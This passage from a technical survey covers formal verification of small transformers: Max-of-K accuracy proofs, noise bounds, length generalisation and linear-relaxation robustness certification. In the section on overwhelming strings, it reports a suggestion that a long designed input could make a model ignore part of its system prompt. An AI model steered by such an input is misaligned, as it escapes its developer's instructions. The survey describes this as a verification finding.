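$$a\,c-(1-a)\,h-e>0$$

The number that receives the most attention may not be the one that does the most harm. The proof combines the most attention with the most harm anyway, because finding the worst combination that can actually occur would take too much computation.

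In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, *c* is typically at least 7 and *h* is about 43. Attention to a wrong number can therefore hurt far more than attention to the right one helps, and the proof works only if *a* is close to 1. For an input with one copy of *m* and three copies of *m* − *g*, the left side before subtracting *e* is about −3.1 when the gap *g* is 2, 3.6 when it is 3 and 6.0 when it is 4. If the direct path can remove about 5, the proof needs a gap of 4.

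This requirement limits the bound however good the model is. The share of inputs in which every number is either equal to the maximum or at least *g* below it is almost exactly

$$\left(\frac{65-g}{64}\right)^4$$

That is 83% for a gap of four and 72% for a gap of six. The researchers chose a separate gap for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers, and the gaps were mostly between one and five in the model they examined. Their simple search for these gaps took longer than brute force, but the proof doesn't include the search, only the finished table of gaps and a check that they work.

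The basic sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹ FLOPs and gives an average bound of 70.2%, which falls to 34.9% without what Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff" trick. Suppose two parts of the model both depend on a token *y*. For one value of *y* they contribute +10 and −10, and for another they contribute −10 and +10, so the sum is always zero. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets −20, because it uses a different value of *y* for each part. The trick moves one part's average for each *y* into the other part before taking any minimum. The +10 and −10 then cancel, and the proof has to treat only the small deviations from the average as unknown.

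### Replacing tables with simple patterns

The basic sub-cubic proof still multiplies the model's matrices to get the full QK and direct-path tables. Since the QK table is nearly rank one, a proof can use less compute by calculating the table's main pattern exactly and bounding the rest. The researchers did the same for the direct path.

They tried two ways of bounding the remainder. One uses its largest singular value, which limits how far apart two entries in the same row can be. Only such differences matter, because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the softmax unchanged. The other method is the "max row-diff" trick. Write the remainder as a product of two matrices, let *p* be a row of the first and let *B* be the second. Then

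$$\max_{i,j}\big((pB)_i-(pB)_j\big)\;\le\;\sum_k |p_k|\,\max_{i,j}\big(B_{ki}-B_{kj}\big)$$

The left side uses the same pair of tokens *i* and *j* for all 32 internal coordinates *k*, while the right side uses the worst pair for each coordinate. This can only make the bound larger, so it remains sound. It also takes little computation, because the computer finds the worst pair for each coordinate once and reuses it for all 64 rows.

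Ten ways of handling the remainder of the QK table, five ways of handling the direct path, and the choice of whether to use mean+diff combine to give 100 strategies. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102. The table shows the main ones for K = 4, with bounds averaged over the 151 models. "Quadratic" refers to proofs that bound a part without multiplying out any of its matrices.

| Proof | Growth of cost | FLOPs | Accuracy bound |
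|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $v^3K^2$ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $v^2K^2+v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | $v^2K^2+v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank QK | $v^2K^2+vd^2+v^2d$ | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank QK, singular values only | $v^2K^2+vd^2+v^2d$ | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct path | $v^2K^2+vd+v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | $v^2K^2+vd+v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
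| Low-rank QK and direct path | $v^2K^2+vd^2+vd+v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic QK | $v^2K^2+vd+v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | $v^2K^2+vd+v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The bound of 0.0003% corresponds to about 57 inputs. There are 64 inputs that repeat a single number four times, and the model reliably copies all but the smallest six or seven numbers. The repeated inputs that it copies reliably are presumably the only ones the proof still covers. Every position in them holds the same token, so how the model divides its attention makes no difference.

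With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, the low-rank and quadratic proofs lose accuracy but save almost no computation, since all the sub-cubic proofs take between 2²¹ and 2²² FLOPs. The savings would be larger with a larger vocabulary. But the term $v^2d$ appears in every row below the cubic proof, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its whole table. Even their shortest proofs therefore save computation only on attention and the direct path.

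No proof assistant (a program that checks proofs mechanically) has verified any of the general arguments. The paper gives a full proof for the cubic bound but only a sketch for the sub-cubic ones.

### Does understanding make proofs shorter?

Gross and colleagues also expected that a person who understands how a model works can write a shorter proof about it, so the quality of the proof would measure the quality of the understanding. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs, but because proofs about large models are so hard to get, it gradually turned into a search for a way to measure understanding.

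To test the hypothesis, they measured how much each proof leaves unexplained. Their measure, "unexplained dimensionality", counts the free numbers that one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. With brute force, which relies on no such assumptions, the count is 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the model consists of the five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or roughly 2¹⁴. The count for the sub-cubic proofs is 2¹² or 2¹³.

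Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because a proof has to compute whatever it doesn't explain, which usually takes more operations. The OV circuit offers more interesting evidence. The researchers could describe what this circuit does, but they had no good explanation for how it copies 64 different tokens through only 32 internal dimensions, and it was also the part they failed to compress.

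They found a second link between the accuracy of an explanation and the tightness of the bound. The QK tables of some of the 151 models are closer to rank one, so the explanation "attention depends only on size" fits those models better. For the proofs that use singular values, tightness rose by about 2 percentage points for every increase of 100 in the ratio of the first singular value to the second. This ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. Some link is expected, since these proofs use the second singular value to measure error. The trend was less clear for the other methods.

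Among proofs of similar length, a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. When all the strategies are pooled, however, the proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. The paper identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and a short proof discards details that affect the answer on some inputs. For example, the statement "the model attends to larger numbers and copies them" is true and useful, but it isn't detailed enough to show whether the model answers correctly on the input 62, 62, 62, 63.

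One can also learn something about the model from a short proof. For example, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changes the bound, which shows that the direct path does nearly the same thing whatever the last token is. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that such findings were modest and that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into how the models work.

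### How small errors add up

The quadratic QK proof uses the best-understood part of the model, but its bound is less than half that of the basic sub-cubic proof. The gap comes from a problem the paper calls "compounding structureless noise."

Apart from position, the QK table is a product of four matrices: the embedding table, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding table again. Gross and colleagues removed the largest patterns from each matrix and handled them exactly. The remainders looked like random noise, with entries roughly following a bell curve. Gross and colleagues had to show that these four remainders, multiplied together, could not shift much attention from one token to another.

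The remainders are almost harmless. In the model studied, the largest difference between two entries in the same row of their product is 1.85. Increasing a number by one changes the attention score by about 7 on the same scale, before division by √*d*, so the remainders can offset only about a quarter of a step. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which the researchers wanted to avoid. The table compares this true value with several bounds that take less computation. Its last column divides each figure by 7 to express it in steps.

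| Method | Largest difference within a row | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some matrices out, then use max row-diff | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff applied to one matrix after another | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

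All of these bounds are sound, and they all describe the same harmless noise. But the last one allows the noise to offset 390 steps, and the smallest and largest numbers are only 63 steps apart. A proof using that bound could not show that 63 gets more attention than 0, so its accuracy bound would be vacuous.

The quadratic proofs use the bound of 97. A proof that needs a gap of about four without any noise needs a gap of about 18 when noise could offset another 14 steps. The formula for the share of inputs with a given gap then gives (47/64)⁴, or 29%, a rough estimate that is close to the 31.6% Gross and colleagues obtained.

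The bounds grow so quickly because a worst-case calculation ignores cancellation. Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have size 1 and random signs, most of them cancel and the sum is typically about 6, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is 32. A product of four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, and the gap between the typical and the worst case widens with each round. Ruling out the worst case requires a reason why the signs don't all match, and there is no such reason to point to when the numbers look random. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

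Estimating the effect of the remainders by assuming they are random, instead of bounding it, can give too low a figure, as an experiment in the paper shows. The researchers replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers of the same typical size, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders still contained some structure that the analysis had missed. The errors were larger for larger numbers. The researchers guess that training left these errors in place because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the next largest number, so a little noise does less damage.

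For this model, multiplying the four matrices together easily avoids the problem. Gross agreed with Filan that this would be computationally feasible even in a large model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The matrices can't be multiplied together when an MLP layer's nonlinear function comes between them, so a proof then has to consider the different ways that function could act on the noise.

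## Proofs about long inputs

The Max-of-4 proofs cover inputs of four tokens, while language models read thousands. Length changes how attention behaves, because softmax divides the same total among however many tokens there are. The Max-of-4 models give each number, on average, 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it. Suppose a model had the same tables but could read longer inputs. If an input contains one 63 and *n* copies of 62, attention gives 63 a margin over 62 of

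$$\frac{3.44-n}{3.44+n}\times 21.7$$

The margin of 1.5 found earlier for three copies of 62 falls to −1.6 for four copies and −5.9 for six. The direct path can add at most 5.1, so the model might still be right with four or five copies. With six or more, 62 gets a higher logit than 63 and the model is wrong.

Inputs with a single 63 and four or more copies of 62 hardly affect average accuracy, because they make up only about one in 21,000 random inputs of 20 numbers. But anyone who knows about the weakness can write one.

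### Why attention spreads out

With a wider gap between the numbers, the failure still occurs, but only on longer inputs. It takes 12 copies of 61, 41 of 60, or 141 of 59 to outweigh one 63. Among 1,000 tokens, a single 63 is sure to get more attention than all the others together only if each of them is at least six lower. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives the general rule that, to single out one token among *n* others, its attention score must exceed theirs by about log *n*.

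An ordinary transformer cannot meet this requirement at every length, whatever its weights, because of the cap on attention weights that Hahn used. The cap is $e^{\delta}/n$, where n is the number of tokens in the input and δ is the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that with a finite vocabulary δ has a ceiling in every layer, so every head must spread its attention thinly once the input is long enough. They also measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over its heads was 5.69, and at that length a head with this δ can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. The largest value was 14.78, for which the cap has no effect on inputs shorter than 2.6 million tokens.

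To measure the effect on accuracy, the same researchers trained a network with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report its class. During training, each set had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

Sharper attention fixes only part of this. Mohsenvand repeated the experiment, then replaced softmax in the trained networks with a rule that gives all the attention to the item with the highest score. With 4,096 items, accuracy rose from 17.6% to only 36.3%. The remaining errors arose because the networks had learned to score some classes higher than others, by a few thousandths of the full range of priorities. That difference hardly matters among 16 items, but among thousands it often changes which item scores highest.

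### Bounding the chance of a bad input

A bound on average accuracy can allow for errors on some inputs if those inputs are rare enough. Training also does little to make a model handle rare inputs correctly. For example, more than 99.8% of all strings of 100 fair coin tosses have 35 to 65 heads, so a model trained on such strings can rely on the count staying in that range. A proof can use the same division by showing that the model is right on typical inputs and bounding the probability of all the others.

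For Max-of-K, this takes surprisingly little computation. Fix the last token, the largest number *m* and a rival output *r*. For each token *x*, let *w*(*x*) be the exponential of its attention score, and let *g*(*x*) be the amount by which attending to *x* favours *r* over *m*. We can include the direct path in *g*, because the attention weights add up to 1 and adding a constant to every term therefore adds the same constant to the total. We also add an allowance for the effect of position on the logits. Multiplying by the softmax denominator, as in the proof about one-head models, leaves a plain sum. If position has no effect on attention, *r* can beat *m* only if

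$$S=\sum_i w(x_i)\,g(x_i)>0$$

If position does affect attention, each term gets an additional known factor.

The next step is a Chernoff bound, a standard way of showing that a sum of independent random terms is unlikely to be large. For any positive number λ, the quantity $e^{\lambda S}$ is never negative, and it is greater than 1 whenever *S* is positive. Its average is therefore at least the probability of failure:

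$$\Pr[S>0]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda S}\big]\;=\;\prod_i \mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda w(x_i)g(x_i)}\big]$$

Because the tokens are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. For 20 numbers below 64, the computer evaluates 20 averages of at most 64 terms each instead of going through 64²⁰ inputs. Every λ gives a sound bound, so the computer can search for a good λ by trial and error, and the proof doesn't have to show that the chosen λ is the best.

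Fixing the largest number, *m*, means the tokens are no longer independent, because at least one of them must be *m*. The proof therefore treats each choice of positions for *m* as a separate case, in which the other tokens are independent draws from the numbers below *m*. If position has no effect, only the number of copies of *m* matters, which leaves far fewer cases.

Suppose an input has one 63 and ten other tokens. Each of the ten is 62 with probability 1/10, and otherwise so small that it gets no attention. If we ignore the direct path, the model fails when there are four or more 62s, so we can let *S* be the number of 62s minus 3.44. The bound is then

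$$e^{-3.44\lambda}\,\big(0.9+0.1\,e^{\lambda}\big)^{10}$$

With λ = 1, the bound is about 16%, and with the best value, λ ≈ 1.55, it is about 11%. The true probability is 1.3%, so for an input this short, counting the failures directly would be better. For an input ten times longer, with ten copies of 63 and a hundred other tokens, the bound is the old one to the tenth power, or about 4 in 10 billion.

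Finally, the proof adds up the bounds for all rivals and averages over the possible values of *m*. The sum counts an input twice if two rivals beat *m*. This should loosen the bound only slightly, since usually only one number, typically just below the maximum, has a real chance of beating *m*.

The result is a lower bound on accuracy for long random inputs, which brute force could never check. The model still fails on a long run of 62s followed by one 63, but the bound allows for this failure because such inputs are rare. The method also assumes that tokens are independent, and the words of a text are not. For example, the same word pasted a thousand times is almost impossible under independent draws, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the model will handle it correctly.

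### Strings that settle the output

Competition for attention can also help a proof. If many tokens can outweigh a few, a long enough fixed string may determine the output whatever else the input contains. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove this for a trained one-layer model. The input consists of a fixed string *s*, a free string *t* and a fixed last token *q*. The string *s* "overwhelms" the model if the model's top choice is the same for every *t* up to a given length. Unlike the Chernoff bound, this guarantee holds for every input in its domain.

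A proof of this kind usually reveals a weakness. For instance, an overwhelmed model gives the same answer whether or not *t* contains a bug, so it cannot detect one. Stambler and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could use such a string to make a model ignore part of its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer.

Their proof rests on a quantity called the worst-case deviation, *W*. It is the largest amount by which any token's logit can differ between two allowed inputs:

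$$W=\max_{X,X'}\,\max_k\,\big|z_k(X)-z_k(X')\big|$$

Run the model once, on any allowed input *X*, and let *g* be the margin of the top token over the runner-up. On any other allowed input, the top token's logit is lower by at most *W* and a rival's is higher by at most *W*. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2*W*, and the top choice cannot change if

$$W<\frac{g}{2}$$

For example, suppose the two highest logits are 12 and 9, and *W* is 1.4. On every other allowed input, the token that had the logit of 12 has a logit of at least 10.6, and every other token has one of at most 10.4.

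The algorithm now needs an upper bound on *W* without trying every *t*. In this model, attention and the MLP both read the normalised vectors, and the model adds their outputs to the last token's normalised vector. Let *N* be the most that this vector can change, *A* the most that the output of attention can change, and $\ell_{\text{MLP}}$ and $\ell_U$ the Lipschitz constants of the MLP and the unembedding (the largest factors by which they can magnify a difference). Then

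$$W\;\le\;\ell_U\,\big(A+\ell_{\text{MLP}}\,N+N\big)$$

The paper normalises each coordinate separately. It subtracts the coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both taken over all positions, so the free text affects even the last token's vector. The algorithm bounds the mean by giving every free token the lowest value in the vocabulary, and then the highest. If the values lie between −1 and 1, 20 free tokens can move the mean by up to 1 in an input of 40 tokens, but only by up to 0.08 in an input of 500. The algorithm bounds the variance similarly. It then lets the normalisation vary independently of the text, which is sound but includes combinations that no text can produce. Standard layer normalisation treats each position separately, so in a one-layer model with a fixed last token, *N* would be zero.

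The algorithm bounds attention by computing the lowest and highest score each position could have. Let *F* be the smallest possible sum of the exponentials of the fixed tokens' scores, and *R* the largest possible sum for the free tokens. The free tokens then get at most *R*/(*F* + *R*) of the attention. Suppose every fixed token has a score of at least 0 and every free token a score of at most 2. Twenty free tokens could then get at most 45% of the attention when there are 180 fixed tokens, 24% when there are 480 and 3% when there are 5,000. The bound on *A* combines this share with the largest vectors the free tokens could contribute, and adds terms for how much the share changes the fixed tokens' contribution.

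The published bound for arbitrary free text has a gap. It accounts for changes in the total attention on the fixed tokens, but not for shifts in attention among them. These shifts can happen because the free text alters the normalisation, which changes the fixed tokens' scores. The gap disappears when the normalisation is the same for every allowed text, as it was in the experiments.

The bound for the MLP requires only its Lipschitz constant, $\ell_{\text{MLP}}$, because the MLP processes each position separately. The free text can affect the MLP's input only through the normalisation, so the MLP's output changes by at most $\ell_{\text{MLP}}N$.

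### What the algorithm proved

Stambler and colleagues tested a one-layer model of width 512 that they trained on AG News, a collection of news articles. It used the tokenizer of BERT, an earlier Google language model. The fixed strings had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random characters, sentences from AG News, or "what is it" repeated. The last token was always a question mark.

The free text could only be a reordering of one passage, from either *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. Reordering a passage leaves every mean and variance unchanged, so *N* is zero and only attention can vary. Attention still depends on the order because the model's scores depend on the distance between tokens. A simple bound uses the worst token from the passage for each position, even if that means using the same token everywhere. A linear programme gives a tighter bound by spreading each token over the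 positions so that its shares add up to one.

The bound on *W* generally fell as the fixed string got longer, but it fell steadily only for the repeated phrase. Otherwise, it was nearly flat up to about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply at that length and again at about 350. The paper doesn't explain these drops. For some of the longer strings, the bound was less than half the margin, which proved that no reordering of the passage could change the next token.

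A passage of 25 different tokens has about 10²⁵ orderings, far too many to test. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 there are about 10¹¹² strings of that length, and the experiments prove something about only a tiny fraction of them. It is also much easier to show that the order of some words doesn't affect a model's output than to show that the words themselves don't.

The researchers then let the model continue writing. If the first generated token is the same for every allowed *t*, it becomes part of the fixed text and the algorithm can run again. With the *Hamlet* passage and a repeated or random fixed string, the bound stayed roughly constant and the guarantee held. With the longer Hemingway passage, or with news sentences as the fixed string, the bound rose after a few tokens and the proof failed. The true deviation may have been much smaller than the bound, so this failure doesn't show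 that the output began to depend on the free text.

*W* goes to zero if the fixed string is a single repeated token, the model has no positional encoding, and the free text makes up a vanishing share of the input. The margin does not shrink, because we can measure it with the repeated token in the free positions as well, and the model's output on this uniform input is the same at every length. So if the model has a clear top choice on the uniform input, enough repetitions will prevent any free text of fixed length from changing it. The researchers say that Lipschitz constants could extend the method to deeper models, but that the bounds would be too loose to use.

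### From short inputs to longer ones

Developers would like to check a model on short inputs and conclude that it also works on long ones. Success that carries over in this way is called length generalisation. It can fail badly, as it does for the Max-of-4 tables on six copies of 62. A theorem about length generalisation has to specify how long the short inputs must be.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first explicit bounds. They compare two transformers, which we can think of as a correct one and a trained one. If the two transformers' outputs differ by at most ε on every input of up to *N* tokens, they differ by at most a constant times ε on inputs of any length.

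The proof replaces each long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect. Attention returns an average, so what matters is the proportions of the tokens and not their number. If 600,000 As and 400,000 Bs receive equal attention, three As and two Bs give the same average. The correct model does nearly the same on the long input as on the short one, and so does the trained model. Since the two models agree on the short input, they must nearly agree on the long one. For one layer, the required length is at most of the order of

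$$N\sim\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\;\frac{L^2\,\Delta^7\,v^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, *L* is a measure of the size of the weights, and *v* is the size of the vocabulary. The model's position vectors repeat every Δ tokens, and τ is the distance over which relative position affects attention. With 16 bits and a gap of 1, the first term is 65,536 tokens. With a gap of one half, it rises to more than 4 billion. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the factor *v*⁶ alone is about 10²⁸. The formula is more useful for understanding what makes a task hard to extend than for choosing a training length.

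In experiments with small one- and two-layer transformers, the error levelled off as inputs got longer. The plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer and higher when the task was more complex. Both findings fit the theory.

However, the theorem doesn't cover ordinary models like the one at the start of this section, because it depends on a change to the transformer. Izzo and colleagues multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts the spreading of attention. With this change, a single 63 among 1,000 tokens would get about 5,100 times as much attention as each 62, instead of 3.44 times, which is more than all the other tokens combined. For two layers, they apply the logarithm only to the part of the score that depends on relative position, and their bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

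Exact agreement is harder to guarantee. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for all transformers with two or more layers, if the precision of attention may grow with the input. Such transformers can compare counts of symbols, which is enough to check whether the counts solve a given polynomial equation. One can therefore build a transformer that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If a sufficient length were computable, one could find out whether a solution exists by trying all strings up to that length. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. The result is consistent with the two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues, who require only approximate agreement, because a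 yes-or-no answer can depend on a difference smaller than any fixed ε.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that for some classes of transformers, no algorithm can decide whether any input produces a given output. The question becomes decidable once input length is limited. Real models have such a limit, but trying all inputs up to it would take far too long.

Yang and colleagues proved that for fixed-precision models, too, a finite length is enough. That length is exponential in the size of the model, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain why a finite length suffices for fixed-precision models without positional encodings. They describe the comparison of two such models as a machine that reads one symbol at a time and can never return to a state it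 has left. If the models disagree on a long string, they still disagree after every symbol that doesn't change the machine's state is deleted. The shortened string is no longer than the longest possible chain of states, so two models that agree on all strings up to that length agree on all strings.

Nobody can test every string up to such a length, so Henry and colleagues also considered random samples. They assume an idealised learner that fits its training data perfectly. If the training strings are long enough and numerous enough, the learner's error rate on longer random strings is small, with high probability. But if the strings only just reach the critical length *C*, the guarantee requires about *v*^*C* times as many, because very few contain the sequence of symbols that would reveal a disagreement. Using longer training strings can therefore help far more than adding short ones.

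Some trained networks have proofs that cover inputs of every length, but these networks don't use softmax. Mohsenvand built a layer that counts how many items pass certain tests and outputs only yes-or-no results, so it has no attention weights to spread out. Working alongside a frozen language model, the layer learned to answer whether one person is another's ancestor, given up to 16 statements about parents. Because the layer handles only a finite number of patterns, a computer can check all of them. To prove the "no" answers, the check maps every family tree with that answer onto one small template. To prove the "yes" answers, it shows that the layer can join chains of statements of any length. All 23 layers that had learned the task passed, and Lean, a proof assistant, also verified the proof for nine of them. The guarantee assumes that the language model reads each statement correctly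 and that nobody is their own ancestor. The layer also needs more computation than ordinary attention, because the time for each pass grows with the cube of the number of items rather than the square.

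## Adding MLP layers and normalisation

The Max-of-4 proofs multiply a model's matrices together into tables, which is impossible across the nonlinear function in an MLP layer. In the models below, this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If the sign of a neuron's input is known, ReLU is linear and causes no difficulty. Otherwise, there are two cases to consider, and 512 such neurons give 2⁵¹² combinations.

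A proof can avoid these cases by using a Lipschitz constant, as the proof about overwhelming strings does, but it must then assume that the MLP magnifies every difference by the largest possible factor. Two more informative approaches are to bound each operation separately, accepting some looseness at every step, or to work out what the MLP computes and then prove that the trained weights come close to computing it.

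### Replacing curves with lines and planes

The first approach is called linear relaxation. It encloses a curve between two straight lines, which are easy to carry through the next matrix multiplication. Suppose a ReLU's input *x* lies between −1 and 3. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, (−1, 0) and (3, 3). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With the upper line, a slope of 0 encloses an area of 6 and a slope of 1 encloses an area of 2, so the usual rule chooses 1:

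$$x\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\tfrac34(x+1)$$

At *x* = 0, the bounds are 0 and 0.75, and the true value is 0.

Lines are more useful than a plain range because they show how the output depends on the input. Suppose the next step computes ReLU(*x*) − *x*, which is between 0 and 1 when *x* is between −1 and 3. Subtracting the range of *x* from the ReLU's range of 0 to 3 shows only that the result is between −3 and 4. Subtracting *x* from both lines gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of ¾ − ¼*x*, which is at most 1, so in this case the bounds are exact.

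A product of two uncertain numbers needs planes instead of lines. If *x* and *y* are both between −1 and 1, then

$$-x-y-1\;\le\;xy\;\le\;x-y+1$$

When *x* and *y* are both 0, the product is 0, but the bounds are −1 and 1. No other planes would give tighter bounds there. The product is 1 at the opposite corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so an upper plane must have a height of at least 1 at both, and therefore also at their midpoint, (0, 0). Similarly, the product is −1 at the other two corners, so a lower plane can be no higher than −1 at (0, 0).

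### Why attention is harder to bound

An ordinary neural network multiplies uncertain numbers only by known weights and applies each nonlinear function to a single number. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so each attention score is a sum of products of uncertain numbers. With 32 coordinates, each between −1 and 1, the bounding planes put the sum between −32 and 32 at a point where it is 0. Softmax then applies an exponential to the scores, and the model multiplies the resulting uncertain weights by uncertain value vectors. Every position's output also depends on every other position, so there are many more dependencies to track.

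*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for verifying transformers in this way. The method splits softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bounds each one. For the exponential, the upper line joins the ends of the curve and the lower line is a tangent. The sum of the exponentials becomes a denominator, so its lower bound must stay above zero, which restricts the choice of tangent. For a score between 0 and 4, the tangent at the midpoint is negative at 0, so the method uses the tangent at 0.99, which is only just positive at 0. At a score of 4, this lower bound is 10.8, while the exponential is 54.6.

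The researchers tested the method on small models, with one to three layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative. The models used vectors of 256 numbers in the attention layers and 512 in the MLPs. The reviews came from Yelp and from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences about films. For each of ten correctly classified examples, the researchers let one word's vector move by up to ε and searched for the largest ε at which they could prove that the classification stayed the same. The table gives the average of this "certified radius", measured as straight-line distance. It also gives the radius from interval bounds, which track only ranges, and the distance to the nearest word that changes the classification.

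| Reviews | Layers | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

For any one example, the largest safe radius lies between the certified radius and the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. On Yelp, that distance is about 2 times the certified radius with one layer and about 15 times with three. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, because a vector that isn't a word could change the answer at a shorter distance. But the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer hardly varies with depth, which suggests that the gap widens mostly because the bounds get looser.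 Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to bound tightly.

The certified radii can also show which words matter to a classification, since a small radius means the classification is proven to hold only for small changes to that word. On 100 SST sentences, the radii identified emotionally charged words such as "terrible" and "great" more reliably than the gradient, a standard measure of how strongly the output responds to tiny changes.

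### Dividing by an uncertain number

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the division can make a bound too loose to be useful. If the difference between a coordinate and the mean could be anywhere from −1 to 1, its square could be 0, and the linear lower bound on the square is also 0. When this is true of many coordinates, the proof must allow for a standard deviation close to 0, and therefore for very large outputs, even if the coordinates can never all equal the mean at the same time.

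For a one-layer Yelp model with standard normalisation, the average certified radius was only 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. For a model trained without the division by the standard deviation, it was 48%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% with the division and 91.5% without it. Shi and colleagues therefore left the division out of their main experiments, so the radii in the table are for models they had altered to make verification easier.

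### Tighter bounds on attention

Later work tightened the bounds on individual operations. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), Wei, Wu and colleagues bounded softmax as a whole, with a convex function below it and a concave one above. The logarithm of an attention weight is

$$\log a_i = s_i-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

which is already a concave function of the scores. To get from there to the weight itself, one has to take a single exponential, and replacing that exponential with a straight line above it gives a concave upper bound. This avoids adding up the errors from a separate bound on each exponential, the reciprocal and the product.

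Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds on products. The product *xy* has a second upper plane, −*x* + *y* + 1, which is as valid as the first. Each plane is loose where the other is tight. At *x* = 1 and *y* = −1, for example, the product is −1, the first plane has a height of 3 and the second a height of −1. Using the lower of the two everywhere would be best, but the result is no longer a plane. Liu and colleagues rewrote it with a ReLU. If *A* and *B* are the heights of the two planes, then

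$$\min(A,B)=A-\text{ReLU}(A-B)\;\le\;(1-\alpha)A+\alpha B$$

for any α between 0 and 1. The right side comes from replacing the ReLU with its lower line of slope α, and it is a plane again. With α = ½, the two planes average to a constant height of 1, so the bound never exceeds the largest value the product can take. Either plane alone reaches 3.

Their faster version sets each α to 0 or 1 by the same area rule as for an ordinary ReLU. The slower version adjusts all the α values by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin is positive. Every choice of α is sound, as with λ in the Chernoff bound. In one case, the slower version took about 800 steps to prove that a classification was stable, which the 2020 method had failed to prove.

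Liu and colleagues tested models with one, two, three and six layers, all with vectors of 512 numbers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They again used Yelp and SST reviews and changed one word at a time, with 140 cases for each of ten models. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes in a vector's coordinates. By that measure, the average radius in the 2020 study fell from 1.8 with one layer to 0.28 with three on Yelp, and from 2.7 to 1.0 on SST. The new methods did about as well as the 2020 method with one layer, and certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large with six. But the slower version averaged 973 seconds on the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method.

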